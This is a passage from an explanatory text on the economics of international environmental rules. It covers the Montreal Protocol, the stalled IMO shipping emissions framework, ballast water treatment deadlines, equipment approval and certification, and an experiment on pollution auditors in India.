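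Developing countries had used little of these chemicals, wanted cheap refrigerators, and saw no reason to pay for damage that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, to which industrialised countries contribute. It pays the extra cost of complying, for example when a factory has to replace its production line to use a different coolant. This reduces *C*, the cost to the operator in the earlier compliance condition.

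The fund's budget for its first three years was about $240 million, which would have bought segregated tanks for only 48 tankers. For 2024 to 2026, the parties agreed on $965 million. China and India, the two countries whose future demand worried the others most, joined after the fund was set up.

The trade limits applied to countries outside the treaty. From 1990, parties could not import the controlled chemicals from those countries. Later restrictions covered exports to them and imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits. The parties also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFCs, but decided that this was impractical.

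Such limits can make it worthwhile for a state to join once enough others have. In the earlier example with 100 states, each state does 9.5 better by staying out, however many others install the equipment. Suppose that every member restricts trade with outsiders, which reduces an outsider's payoff by 0.2 per member and barely affects the members' own. Once 48 other states belong, an outsider loses 9.6 in trade, slightly more than it gains by free riding, so it joins. With fewer members, it stays out. If each restriction hurts the member as much as the outsider, the tipping point rises to 74 other members, because a state that joins loses trade with those still outside.

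Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) reach a similar conclusion in theory in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. They argue that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which states may still all stay out if each expects the others to.

Members must also be willing to carry out the threat of trade restrictions. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions covered a small group of chemicals and products, and they protected members' own manufacturers of substitutes from cheaper CFCs. Restrictions are much harder to apply to carbon dioxide, because almost every traded product involves some emissions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends breaking the climate problem into separate but linked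 agreements.

How much the trade limits achieved is uncertain. *Earth stewardship* partly credits the threat of them for the protocol's success, but the fund and the arrival of substitutes also helped, and many countries had made large cuts before they ratified. Because almost every country joined, the parties seldom had to show whether they would maintain the limits against a major economy.

### The IMO Net-Zero Framework

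The United States used its market to push other countries towards a costly rule for tankers, and in 2025 it used the same kind of power to stop another costly rule.

The Net-Zero Framework is a proposed addition to MARPOL that would cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships. Its two elements are a global fuel standard and a price on emissions (IMO 2025). Ships would have to reduce the emissions from each unit of energy they use, and those that missed the targets would buy "remedial units". The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. The framework is a performance standard because owners could choose how to meet the targets or pay instead.

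In April 2025, governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, which left only formal adoption. China, India, Japan and the European Union voted in favour. *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the scheme could have raised up to $15 billion a year from 2030.

That August, US cabinet members (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025) said that the United States would not accept any environmental agreement that unfairly burdened it. Four days before the October meeting opened, the administration was considering visa restrictions on countries that voted for the framework, and might block ships registered in those countries from American ports, according to Supply Chain Dive.

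Delegates also fought over procedure. MARPOL amendments normally take effect by tacit acceptance, binding the parties after a fixed period unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage. Counting inaction as consent has helped costly rules pass. Schuler's sources said that the United States and Saudi Arabia wanted explicit acceptance instead, which would require governments to actively approve the change. Bureau Veritas' *Marine environment protection committee*, a classification society's summary of the meeting, says that this dispute hardened the divide among delegates.

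On 17 October 2025, governments voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to put off the decision for a year. Singapore had proposed the delay, and Saudi Arabia called the vote.

Governments did not adopt the framework in 2026 either. At a meeting that ended on 4 December, they agreed on an outline for a new text instead of reopening the special session that could have adopted the framework. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that talks in April 2027 will concentrate on the new text, not the framework approved in 2025. The new rules would enter into force in 2029, and the first compliance period would start in 2030. Substantive changes must circulate for six months before adoption (*IMO chief warns of another six-month delay*, Cyprus Mail, 2026), so governments are unlikely to adopt anything before late 2027.

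The new outline is also weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline drops the two levels of emission targets, at least at first, and leaves the numbers open. Companies that missed a target could invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on the investment. Shipping states had accepted a costly rule in 1978 to avoid a costlier one. Most governments still backed the original framework in 2026, but they accepted a weaker text as the basis for talks to avoid another deadlock.

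The draft faced obstacles besides American pressure. Sixteen states, many of them oil producers with their own reasons to resist, had opposed it before the United States made its October threats. The April and October votes were also on different questions, so some governments that voted for delay may have wanted more time. But the threat was well suited to flag states, whose registries are worth little if their ships cannot enter major ports. An environmental observer quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* counted Panama and Liberia, two of the largest registries, among the opponents in 2026.

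The cost was also higher than for segregated ballast tanks. Cyprus Mail gives Singapore prices for October 2026 of $22.78 per gigajoule for ordinary fuel oil and $48.47 for sustainable methanol. A ship that burns 10,000 tons of fuel oil a year, at about 40 gigajoules a ton, would pay roughly $10 million more a year if it switched completely. That is about 20 times the yearly cost of the tanks, or perhaps five times after adjusting for inflation since 1980. The framework would not have required a complete switch at the start, but owners knew the targets would tighten.

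High compliance may have strengthened the opposition. A guest on the podcast Cleaning Up (2025) suggested that the United States fought the rule so hard because ships generally obey MARPOL, and the rule would therefore have reduced demand for oil and gas. A government has little reason to spend diplomatic effort on defeating a rule that everyone will ignore. The guest's explanation is speculation about motives, though it fits the view of Downs and his co-authors that deep commitments are harder to sustain than shallow ones.

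Europe could still try to start the process alone, as the United States did with double hulls. The European Union and Britain already have rules similar to the framework, and the German shipowners' association wants global rules partly because it fears distorted competition. A regional fuel rule is less likely to spread worldwide than a hull rule, however, because a ship can burn cleaner fuel on a voyage to Rotterdam and ordinary fuel on the next one to Houston. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* describes the risk that an owner pays extra for clean fuel at one port and gets no credit for it at the next.

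## Deadlines and phase-in schedules

Governments that require ships to carry a piece of equipment must also set a deadline for installing it. They adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention in February 2004 but postponed its main standard three times, and the standard did not apply to every ship it covers until 8 September 2024.

Ballast water carries living organisms from one port to another. King (2016), in *Ocean Health and the Economics of Global Ballast Water Regulations*, estimates that species spread this way cause tens of billions of dollars in losses a year. He estimates that a ballast water management system (BWMS), which kills or removes the organisms, cost $1 million to $3 million per ship.

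The convention has two standards. D-1 lets a ship comply by exchanging at least 95 per cent of its ballast water out at sea. D-2 limits the living organisms in the water a ship discharges. For example, each cubic metre must contain fewer than ten that measure 50 micrometres or more. D-2 is a performance standard, but most owners need a ballast water management system to meet it. DNV's *MEPC 71 agrees to implementation dates for ballast water treatment systems* (2017) therefore treats a ship's D-2 date as the date by which it must have the equipment.

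### What a deadline contains

Every deadline needs a trigger, the event that starts the obligation for a particular ship. If the trigger is a calendar date, every ship must comply by the same day. If it is the build date, only new ships must comply. This is cheaper because the shipyard can design the equipment in, but old ships may sail without it for decades. If it is a survey date, each existing ship must comply at its next scheduled inspection. This spreads the work out, since ships need a renewal survey at least every five years, and many go into dry dock for it anyway.

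The original schedule in the Centre for International Law's text of the *2004 International Convention for the Control and Management of Ships' Ballast Water* combined all of these.

| Ship built | Ballast capacity (cubic metres) | D-2 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2009 | 1,500 to 5,000 | From 2014 |
| Before 2009 | Under 1,500 or over 5,000 | From 2016 |
| 2009 or later | Under 5,000 | From the start |
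| 2009 to 2011 | 5,000 or more | From 2016 |
| 2012 or later | 5,000 or more | From the start |

A ship with a 2014 or 2016 compliance date had to comply by its first intermediate or renewal survey after the anniversary of its delivery in that year, rather than by 1 January.

The convention exempts warships and most ships that stay in one country's waters. Governments may also exempt a ship that sails only between specified ports, for up to five years at a time. A ship that joined an approved trial of a promising treatment technology before its D-2 date got five extra years to comply. This extension probably helped other owners meet the deadline, because the equipment needed testing at sea before 40,000 of them bought it.

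National rules can add their own exceptions. Transport Canada's *September 08, 2024, deadline to be met* (2024) gives vessels built before 2009 until September 2030 to comply. This exception is probably meant for ships that stay in domestic and Great Lakes waters.

### Tacit acceptance

How easily governments can change a deadline depends on whether an amendment can take effect when most of them do not respond. In early shipping treaties, an amendment took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted several amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force.

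IMO's later treaties, including MARPOL, use tacit acceptance for amendments to their technical rules, so a party that does not reply is treated as having accepted. If a treaty has 90 parties and 40 accept an amendment, 10 object and 40 do not reply, the amendment fails under the old procedure, which required acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, or 60. Under tacit acceptance, if blocking an amendment takes objections from more than a third of the parties, the same amendment passes because it has only 10 of the 31 objections needed to block it.

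Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. In July 2017, for instance, governments extended the strictest limits on nitrogen oxides from ship engines to the Baltic and North Seas. IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its Seventy-First Session* (2017) set 1 July 2018 as the date of acceptance and 1 January 2019 as the date of entry into force. Often few governments object, and the University of Oregon's treaty database records a single objection to one set of MARPOL amendments by the 1999 acceptance date.

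A government that objects to a ballast water amendment isn't bound by it, but its ships must still comply in other parties' ports. Those parties regard the objector as a non-party for that amendment, and they must not treat non-parties' ships more favourably than their own.

Tacit acceptance works only for treaties already in force. A new convention has to wait for ratifications. The Ballast Water Management Convention could enter into force only 12 months after 30 states with at least 35 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage had joined. It had 30 parties years before it had the tonnage, which gave the largest registries considerable power over the timing. It met both conditions on 8 September 2016 and entered into force a year later.

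By July 2017 the treaty had 60 parties, which held about 68 per cent of world tonnage, so much of the world's fleet joined only when the treaty was certain to take effect. Some large flag states may have decided that they could better influence the schedule as parties.

### Three postponements

IMO's *Application of the International Convention for the Control and Management of Ships' Ballast Water* (2007), an assembly resolution, recommended the first postponement because it was doubtful that approved systems would be available for the first ships that needed them. Ships built in 2009 with less than 5,000 cubic metres of ballast would have until the end of 2011 at the latest to comply. The postponement made no practical difference, because the convention was not yet in force in 2011.

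By December 2013, the compliance dates for new ships had passed and the first date for older ships was less than a month away, but the treaty was not yet in force. If the original schedule had still applied when the treaty entered into force in 2017, almost every existing ship would have needed a ballast water management system (BWMS) at its next survey, even if that was an intermediate one. IMO's second resolution on the *Application* of the convention (2013) cited the long wait for entry into force, and the resulting uncertainty for shipowners, as the reason for a new schedule. Under that schedule, ships whose dates had passed would comply at their first renewal survey after entry into force, which turned out to mean by September 2022.

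The third change came in July 2017, two months before the treaty took effect. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Pushes Back Ballast Water Compliance Dates* names Brazil, the Cook Islands and India among the governments that wanted more time. The change broadly followed a proposal first made by Liberia, one of the largest registries, according to Maritime Professional's *BWMC Amendments Good for Shipping, Environment* (2017). New ships had to have a ballast water management system (BWMS) on delivery. Most existing ships had until their first renewal survey after 8 September 2019, so the last of them would comply by September 2024.

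Governments could not amend the convention before it entered into force, so IMO's *Implementation of the BWM Convention* (2017) asked the parties to follow the new schedule immediately, whatever the convention's text required, and to adopt the amendment later. The stated reasons were again uncertainty and the need to plan. Ship Technology reported that the sponsors also wanted installations spread over a defined period.

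The 2017 schedule delayed the five-year installation period by two years without lengthening it. Existing ships would have complied between September 2017 and September 2022 under the 2013 schedule, and between September 2019 and September 2024 under the new one. Few installations were due in the two added years. Chris McMenemy, who ran a ballast treatment firm and so had equipment to sell, objected to this delay. In Ship Technology's *Delaying ballast water compliance buys shippers time*, he called the plan "hardly a compromise" and said he would have preferred a phase-in over five years.

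### Shipyard capacity

The delay becomes easier to understand with a rough calculation. Assume that 40,000 ships need a BWMS and that the world's shipyards can install 8,000 a year:

40,000 / 8,000 = 5 years.

If governments set a two-year deadline, yards can fit at most 16,000 systems in time, leaving at least 24,000 ships, or 60 per cent, without one. A port can detain a few ships without much trouble, but detaining six in ten would severely disrupt its own trade. Owners can foresee this, so they expect a postponement and delay their orders. Without those orders, manufacturers and yards can't justify expanding, so the shortage gets worse and governments postpone the deadline.

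A five-year deadline can also fail if owners delay installation. If they install only 2,000 systems a year for the first three years, 34,000 ships remain, and yards would have to fit 17,000 a year in the last two, more than twice their capacity. Tying each ship's deadline to its renewal survey is meant to prevent this. IBIA's *Industry gets more time to comply with IMO's ballast water management regulation* explains that ships have these surveys at different times, which should avoid a bottleneck at the yards.

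King (2010) expected more than 50,000 ships to need ballast water management systems, or about 10,000 a year for five years, and King (2012) warned that suppliers weren't investing enough to produce them. By May 2019, shipyards had delivered 6,517 new ships with the systems but had retrofitted only 1,200 older ones, according to Clarkson Research figures in Riviera's *Shipyards benefiting from retrofitting*. About 40,000 ships still needed retrofits. Repair yards had handled 20,000 major jobs in the previous three years, which suggested that the work would take six years, one more than the schedule allowed.

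The six-year estimate was probably too pessimistic. Nearly 48,000 ships docking at least once every five years would make more than 9,500 visits a year, but the data include only about 6,700, so the count probably missed some yards. Owners could also retrofit ships during visits they had to make anyway, although a typical retrofit kept the ship in dock for two weeks.

The capacity to meet a deadline also includes approved designs. King (2018), in *Ballast Water Treatment Rollout Should be Revised*, describes a technology-forcing rule, in which regulators set a standard that no existing equipment can meet and a future date for enforcing it. They expect the prospect of sales to lead manufacturers to develop the technology and then build enough factories. King argues that regulators approved equipment too hastily to be certain of its quality, and predicts that the market will not grow much until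 they retest it.

He had some reason to doubt the systems' quality, since many installed ones later performed badly in tests, but he seems to have been too pessimistic about supply. *Ballast Water Management*, the current position statement of the shipowners' association BIMCO, criticizes the systems' reliability in difficult water but does not complain of a shortage.

In the United States, which never joined the convention, the first deadlines arrived before the Coast Guard had approved any equipment. US rules required existing ships to install a system at their first dry-docking after 1 January 2014 or 2016, depending on their ballast capacity. As of September 2016, the Coast Guard had not approved any systems. It accepted some foreign-approved ones for up to five years and gave many other ships extensions. King reports that of the 6,818 ships that discharged ballast in US waters in 2017,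 only 14 used a system with full Coast Guard approval, and about 11 per cent used a temporarily accepted one.

### What the delays cost early installers

Owners had good reason to lobby for delay. At 8 per cent interest, putting off a $2 million installation for two years is worth

$2,000,000 × (1 − 1/1.08²) ≈ $285,000.

For 40,000 ships this comes to more than $11 billion, before counting two years of running costs.

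By the same arithmetic, an owner who took the original dates seriously and installed a $2 million system in 2015, when a competitor could wait until 2022, gave up about $833,000. The early system might also have passed only the older, looser approval tests. IMO promised not to penalise these "early movers" for that, but the promise did not bind the United States, which does not recognise IMO approvals. An owner could therefore install early, follow IMO's rules and still need a different system to discharge in American ports. After three postponements, an owner facing the next equipment rule might sensibly wait to see whether its deadline is postponed too.

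### Moving surveys and laying keels early

If a deadline depends on an event that the owner controls, the owner can reschedule the event to delay compliance. Before the ballast water convention took effect, some owners renewed their oil pollution certificates early, which restarted the five-year period between renewal surveys. A ship due for its survey in 2018 could have it in August 2017 instead and not need another until August 2022.

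Flag states decide whether to allow this. Maritime Professional's *Ballast Water Convention Fate in the Balance* reports that the chief executive of one treatment supplier suspected some of them of using early renewals to attract ships. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but his suspicion fits the competition between registries described earlier.

Under the 2017 agreement, some owners who had surveyed their ships early to gain time had to comply sooner than if they had waited. Suppose two identical ships had surveys due in August 2019. The first was surveyed early, in August 2017, and had to comply at its next survey, in August 2022. The second was surveyed on time, in August 2019, and did not have to comply until August 2024, two years after the first. International Registries' *Ballast Water Management Convention* reports that some owners who had surveyed early felt penalised.

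When a rule depends on a ship's build date, a yard can also keep the ship under the old rules by starting construction early. The ballast water convention, like several other rules, counts a ship as constructed when the yard lays its keel or reaches a similar stage, such as assembling 50 tonnes or 1 per cent of its structure, whichever is less. For a ship with 10,000 tonnes of structural steel, 50 tonnes is 0.5 per cent. A yard can assemble that much quickly and finish the ship years later.

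The strictest nitrogen oxide limits, known as Tier III, gave yards a reason to lay keels early. The limits require emissions about 80 per cent below the first international limits, which usually means extra exhaust equipment. They apply off North America to ships with keels laid from 1 January 2016, and in the Baltic and North Seas to those with keels laid from 1 January 2021. In late 2015 yards reportedly laid an unusual number of keels, some for ships that had no buyer yet. A ship completed in 2019 on one of these keels could legally enter American waters with the older type of engine.

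Regulators can close this gap by also setting order and delivery dates. Knowledge of Sea's *Adopted IMO and ILO requirements coming into force in the future* gives the example of a SOLAS rule that applies to ships ordered from 1 January 2020, with keels laid from 1 July 2020, or delivered from 1 January 2024. Laying a keel early therefore avoids the rule only if the ship is delivered before 2024. Governments have since used the same three-part test for Tier III limits in the Norwegian Sea.

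### Cockpit doors and ADS-B

Aviation regulators have kept some deadlines much better. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to install cockpit doors that could resist forced entry and gunfire. It published the rule in January 2002 and set a deadline of 9 April 2003, which it also applied to foreign airlines flying to the United States. ICAO's standard for larger passenger aircraft followed that November. The doors cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and Congress later contributed $100 million. The FAA announced in April 2003 that the airlines had met the deadline.

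Fifteen months was enough partly because installing a cockpit door is a much smaller job than installing a ballast water management system. There were also only several thousand US airliners to refit, and airlines had a strong commercial reason to reassure their passengers. Cargo ship owners have less commercial incentive to comply, since few have ever lost a customer over the organisms in their ballast water.

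ADS-B Out is closer to ballast water treatment, because much of its benefit goes to people other than those who install it. The equipment broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position so that controllers can follow it without relying on radar. In May 2010 the FAA required it in most busy airspace from 1 January 2020, and estimated that aircraft operators would spend between $2.5 billion and $6.2 billion. Halfway through the period only a small minority of aircraft had it, and the FAA offered owners of light aircraft a $500 rebate to install it. Installations rose sharply only late in the period, but the FAA kept the deadline.

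| Mandate | Rule published | Deadline for existing aircraft | Did the date hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cockpit doors | January 2002 | April 2003 | Yes |
| US ADS-B Out | May 2010 | January 2020 | Yes, with limited waivers |
| European ADS-B Out | 2011 | December 2017 | No, moved to June 2020 and then December 2020 |

The FAA kept its ADS-B deadline by making narrow exceptions. It let operators of some airliners keep using satellite receivers that were not quite accurate enough until the end of 2024, provided they installed the rest of the equipment on time. Owners without ADS-B could still fly in quieter airspace or ask permission for a single flight. The European Union postponed its deadline for everyone in 2014, after delays in certifying equipment, and again in 2020, early in the pandemic. In 2020 it also gave operators with a retrofit plan until June 2023.

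### When a fixed date is credible

Owners will believe a deadline if they think the government could enforce it when it arrives. For that, the phase-in period must first be long enough to cover the time until several approved models are on sale, plus the number of retrofits divided by the number that workshops can do in a year. If approval takes three years and the retrofits take five, a deadline less than eight years away will probably be postponed. A longer one may be postponed too, unless survey dates or interim targets stop owners from leaving the work to the end.

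A deadline also needs legal force when governments announce it. The 2009 date in the ballast water convention had none, because nobody knew when the treaty would enter into force. A new treaty can avoid this problem by counting its deadlines from entry into force. An amendment under tacit acceptance can safely name a calendar date, although governments can later use the same procedure to postpone it.

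A deadline is more likely to hold if one authority controls access to something owners cannot do without, as the FAA does with American airspace. At IMO, the governments that decide on a postponement include flag states, and the shipowners who register with them would benefit from the delay. These governments can also move a deadline earlier, as they did twice with the phase-out of single-hulled tankers, but in that case large oil spills had put them under pressure to act faster.

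Finally, a deadline is enforceable only if few ships miss it. If 38,000 of 40,000 ships have the equipment on the final day, ports can turn away the other 2,000 with little effect on trade. If only 16,000 have it, regulators will probably postpone the deadline, which would reward the owners who waited.

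## Approval of equipment and certification

Before a port can turn away ships that missed a deadline, someone has to establish which ships met it. A surveyor could see whether a ship had segregated ballast tanks, but a ballast water management system (BWMS) can be installed and running without anyone on board knowing whether the water it discharges contains 9 organisms per cubic metre or 9,000. Governments therefore approve each model in advance, and surveyors check each installed unit before the ship receives a certificate.

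| Step | Who does the work | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | Test facility, supervised by a government or its delegate | Manufacturer |
| Installation | Shipyard or contractor | Shipowner |
| Commissioning test | Testing firm independent of the manufacturer | Shipowner or shipyard |
| Survey and certificate | Flag state or a classification society acting for it | Shipowner |
| Annual, intermediate and renewal surveys | Flag state or a classification society acting for it | Shipowner |

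At every step, the company that pays wants the equipment to pass.

### Type approval

**Type approval** is official approval of an equipment model after testing. The current international rules are in IMO's *Code for Approval of Ballast Water Management Systems* (2018). The manufacturer first gives a national maritime administration its drawings, manuals and a list of the conditions that affect the system's performance. An independent test facility then tests the finished product on land and at sea.

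In land-based tests, the facility pumps natural water through the system, stores it in a tank of at least 200 cubic metres and counts the organisms that come out. For an approval that covers all waters, the system must succeed five times in a row in fresh water, brackish water and sea water. Each cubic metre of test water must contain at least 100,000 organisms measuring 50 micrometres or more. Fewer than ten may remain alive after treatment, so the system has to remove or kill more than 99.99 per cent of them.

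In the sea trial, the ship's own crew runs the system for at least six months, and the system must pass three tests in a row. The untreated water needs to contain only slightly more than ten times as many organisms as the limit allows, so a system that kills just over 90 per cent of them can pass. The trial is therefore better evidence that an ordinary crew can keep the equipment running than that the equipment kills nearly all organisms.

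Requiring several successes in a row makes it harder to pass by luck. If a system meets the limit nine times in ten, its chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and its chance of doing so in all three kinds of water is 21 per cent. But a manufacturer that can start again after each failure will probably pass eventually, so the administration also needs to know about the failures. For shipboard tests, the code requires the facility to investigate and report failures.

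Other rules in the code are meant to make equipment harder to bypass. Crews must break a seal to reach parts that don't need routine maintenance, an alarm must sound if water bypasses the system, and the control unit must store its records for at least 24 months. IMO must separately approve the use of chemicals or other active substances, because the treated water could itself harm the sea.

Even a good test covers only some of the conditions a ship will meet. The sea water used in land tests needs to contain only a little more than one milligram of suspended solids per litre, while a muddy harbour may contain far more. Facilities can test the largest models on land at one-hundredth of their size, and the manufacturer then has to show by calculation that the full-size version will work. The certificate lists the system's design limits, but a system with narrow limits can still be approved.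 According to IMO, approval "does not ensure that a given system will work on all ships".

### How weak tests damaged the ballast water rules

IMO issued its first guidelines for approving ballast water equipment in 2005 and revised them in 2008. *Ballast Water Management Advisory 2019*, by the American classification society ABS, compares the revised guidelines with the later code and the separate US rules.

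| | IMO guidelines, 2008 | IMO code, 2018 | US Coast Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinity in land tests | Any two levels | Fresh, brackish and sea water | Each range the approval covers |
| Temperature | No requirement | 0 to 40 °C | No specified range |
| Design limits | No requirement | Tested and listed on the certificate | Conditions listed on the certificate |
| Successes in a row at sea | Three | Three | Five |
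| Organisms that count | Living | Able to reproduce | Living |

The 2008 guidelines let manufacturers avoid testing their equipment in the conditions that suited it least. For example, makers of systems that produce disinfectant from the salt in sea water could skip tests in fresh water. Facilities also stored the treated water for at least five days before testing it, which gave a slow-acting chemical more time to work than it would have on a two-day voyage. Facilities must now run some tests at the shortest storage time the manufacturer claims is enough. ABS also criticises the old test reports for giving too little detail about each test.

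The code is looser than the American rules in one respect. Ultraviolet light can leave an organism alive but unable to reproduce, and the code doesn't count such an organism against a system.

Manufacturers could also choose which country to apply to, and an administration may still approve a system based on tests that another administration supervised. A country that approved systems easily would attract manufacturers, much as a lenient registry attracts shipowners. If one country approves a system and another rejects it, the code requires only that they consult each other.

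In the United States, the Coast Guard itself decides whether to approve a system, and relies on independent laboratories that it has accepted. A manufacturer may submit foreign test results, but a laboratory must first assess how far they meet the American requirements. The Coast Guard gave its first approval on 2 December 2016, to the Norwegian company Optimarin, and had approved 18 systems by May 2019.

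As more systems won approval, the Coast Guard gave shipowners shorter extensions. Ships due in dry dock in 2016 or 2017 could often wait five years, until their next docking. Those due in 2018 typically got 30 months, and the Coast Guard then told owners to expect no more than 12. Owners who had waited could buy equipment that had passed a harder test.

IMO let equipment approved under the weaker guidelines stay in use. The code took effect on 13 October 2019, but until late October 2020 owners could still take delivery of systems approved under the old guidelines by 28 October 2018. A ship may keep such a system after its type approval expires. Because the delivery date decides which rules apply, Lloyd's Register told owners to keep the order and delivery note on board. All of the roughly 7,700 ships that had systems by May 2019 could lawfully have relied on the old approvals.

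Weak approval tests made enforcement awkward. An owner whose water failed a test could reply that a government had approved the equipment, and IMO had promised not to penalise early movers. The weak approval tests had therefore reduced *L*, the owner's loss if caught, for some of the ships most likely to exceed the discharge limit.

### Installation and the commissioning test

A good model can still fail on a particular ship, for example if the yard connects a pipe wrongly. After installation, a surveyor checks that the unit matches its type approval certificate, that the pipes follow the drawings and that the yard has done the work properly. Until 2022, each flag state decided whether to also require a test of the water.

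DNV's *Mandatory BWMS Commissioning Test required from 1 June 2022* describes the current rule. A ship needs a **commissioning test**, a test of the individual unit before it enters service, if the first survey of a new ballast water management system finishes on or after that date. It needs another after replacing the system or making major repairs. Some flag states required the test earlier. Australia required it on larger Australian ships that installed systems after 8 September 2019, according to its Department of Agriculture's *Commissioning Testing of Ballast Water Management Systems* (2019).

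The tester takes one sample as the ship pumps water in and another as it pumps the treated water out. The tester can analyse the samples with quick methods, such as measuring ATP, a molecule found in living cells, instead of counting organisms. The system passes if the treated water meets the limits for the two larger size classes and the system's own sensors work correctly. Testing for bacteria is voluntary.

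The tester uses whatever water is in the harbour, so the test can be much easier to pass than type approval. Suppose a faulty system leaves 0.5 per cent of organisms alive. In a harbour with 1,000 of the larger organisms per cubic metre, it leaves five per cubic metre and passes. In water with 100,000, it leaves 500, which is 50 times the limit.

If the system fails, the owner must look for the cause and repeat the test, which may take place in another port. Changing ports is sensible if conditions in the first port were outside the system's design limits, but it could also let an owner seek out cleaner water. When conditions were outside those limits, Australia allows the ship to sail on a short-term certificate for up to three months. Other flag states can postpone the test if no laboratory is available.

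The tester must be independent of the manufacturer, but the owner or shipyard can still choose and pay the tester. An owner who has just spent $2 million on a system has good reason to want a thorough test while the manufacturer still has to fix any faults. But if each extra day at the yard costs the owner $20,000, the owner may prefer a tester who works quickly and passes the equipment.

After the commissioning test, surveyors return every year and renew the certificate at least every five years. They check records, maintenance and sensor accuracy, but the commissioning rule does not require them to sample the water again unless the owner replaces the system or makes major repairs. A system could therefore stop working properly soon after passing and keep its certificate for years.

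In spring 2026, governments approved changes meant to address this, following a review of experience with the convention (IMO, *MEPC 84th session*). Lloyd's Register's *MEPC 84 Summary Report* describes the new requirement as proof that systems work and are maintained. IMO's secretary-general expected governments to adopt a revised annex at the meeting that opened on 30 November, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief tells shipping nations to deliver on global emissions deal* (2026). DNV (2026) reports that governments have also discussed more challenging test water and endurance tests for type approval.

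### Why owners need the certificate

Once the surveyor is satisfied, the flag state or its delegate issues an International Ballast Water Management Certificate. Ports can ask to see it, and so can companies with their own reasons to avoid an unlawful ship. Cargo owners, for example, don't want their goods stuck on a detained ship, and banks commonly make valid certificates a condition of a ship's mortgage.

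Insurers are especially important to compliance. Most large ships get their liability insurance from mutual associations of shipowners called P&I clubs. The clubs generally require a ship to hold the certificates its flag state requires and to stay in class, meaning that a classification society still accepts its condition. An owner who lets the certificates or class lapse can lose cover. Many ports won't admit an uninsured ship, and an international convention requires large oil tankers to have proof of insurance.

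An owner without a certificate may therefore be unable to trade, even if no inspector boards the ship. At $20,000 a day, 100 days without work cost as much as a $2 million treatment system. As with segregated tanks, the owner faces this threat before the ship takes on any cargo.

Insurers have less reason to worry about ballast water than about hulls. If a hull breaks, they may have to pay for the ship, the cargo and the pollution. If a foreign mussel blocks a power station's water pipes, hardly anyone can prove which ship brought it, so insurers are unlikely to receive a claim. They therefore have reason to ask for the certificate, but little reason to check whether the treatment system works.

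### Classification societies

Classification began in eighteenth-century London, where insurers wanted to know which ships were sound before covering them. At first the insurers paid for the information. Today the shipowner chooses the classification society and pays its fees, although insurers still rely on its assessment.

A flag state that delegates its surveys to a classification society doesn't need its own surveyor in every port, but it still has to make the convention part of its own law. Britain did so only in July 2022, according to *MSN 1908*, a British government notice.

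Few flag states could manage without classification societies. Suppose a registry has 500 ships, each needing one survey a year, spread evenly over 100 ports. It would have only five surveys a year in each port, far too few to keep a surveyor there. A society that acts for 50 such registries would have 250, roughly one every working day. It can also employ specialists in steel, engines and electrical systems, and its surveyor can inspect the hull and the treatment system in the same visit.

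The largest registries include small countries with few shipyards or engineers. If they had to do all the work themselves, ships might wait longer for surveys or get worse ones. Government surveyors would not necessarily be stricter, since registries also compete for shipowners.

But delegation gives the same few organisations several roles. DNV approves firms to carry out commissioning tests, and its surveyors may then receive those firms' results. ABS certifies ships and also reviews designs for one of the Coast Guard's independent laboratories. This makes good use of scarce expertise, but an organisation may be reluctant to find fault with work it approved earlier.

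### Paying auditors to tell the truth

A shipowner who dislikes one classification society's decisions can move to another, so a society with a strict surveyor may lose a customer. The effect of this on surveys is difficult to measure, because a ship's records look the same whether it passed a lenient survey or a strict one. An experiment with pollution auditors in India avoided this problem by sending a second team to repeat the auditors' measurements.

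For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

As safeguards, the state already recertified auditors every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. It could also withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate. Nevertheless, auditors and plant representatives said that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements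 they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, which differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
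- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' readings earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the other plants, without warning the auditors, to measure honesty under the ordinary system. At those plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, probably because a very low figure would have looked suspicious.

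Under the reformed system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, a drop of about 80 per cent. They reported pollution levels 50 to 70 per cent higher than auditors in the other group did. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the difference did not come only from hiring better auditors.

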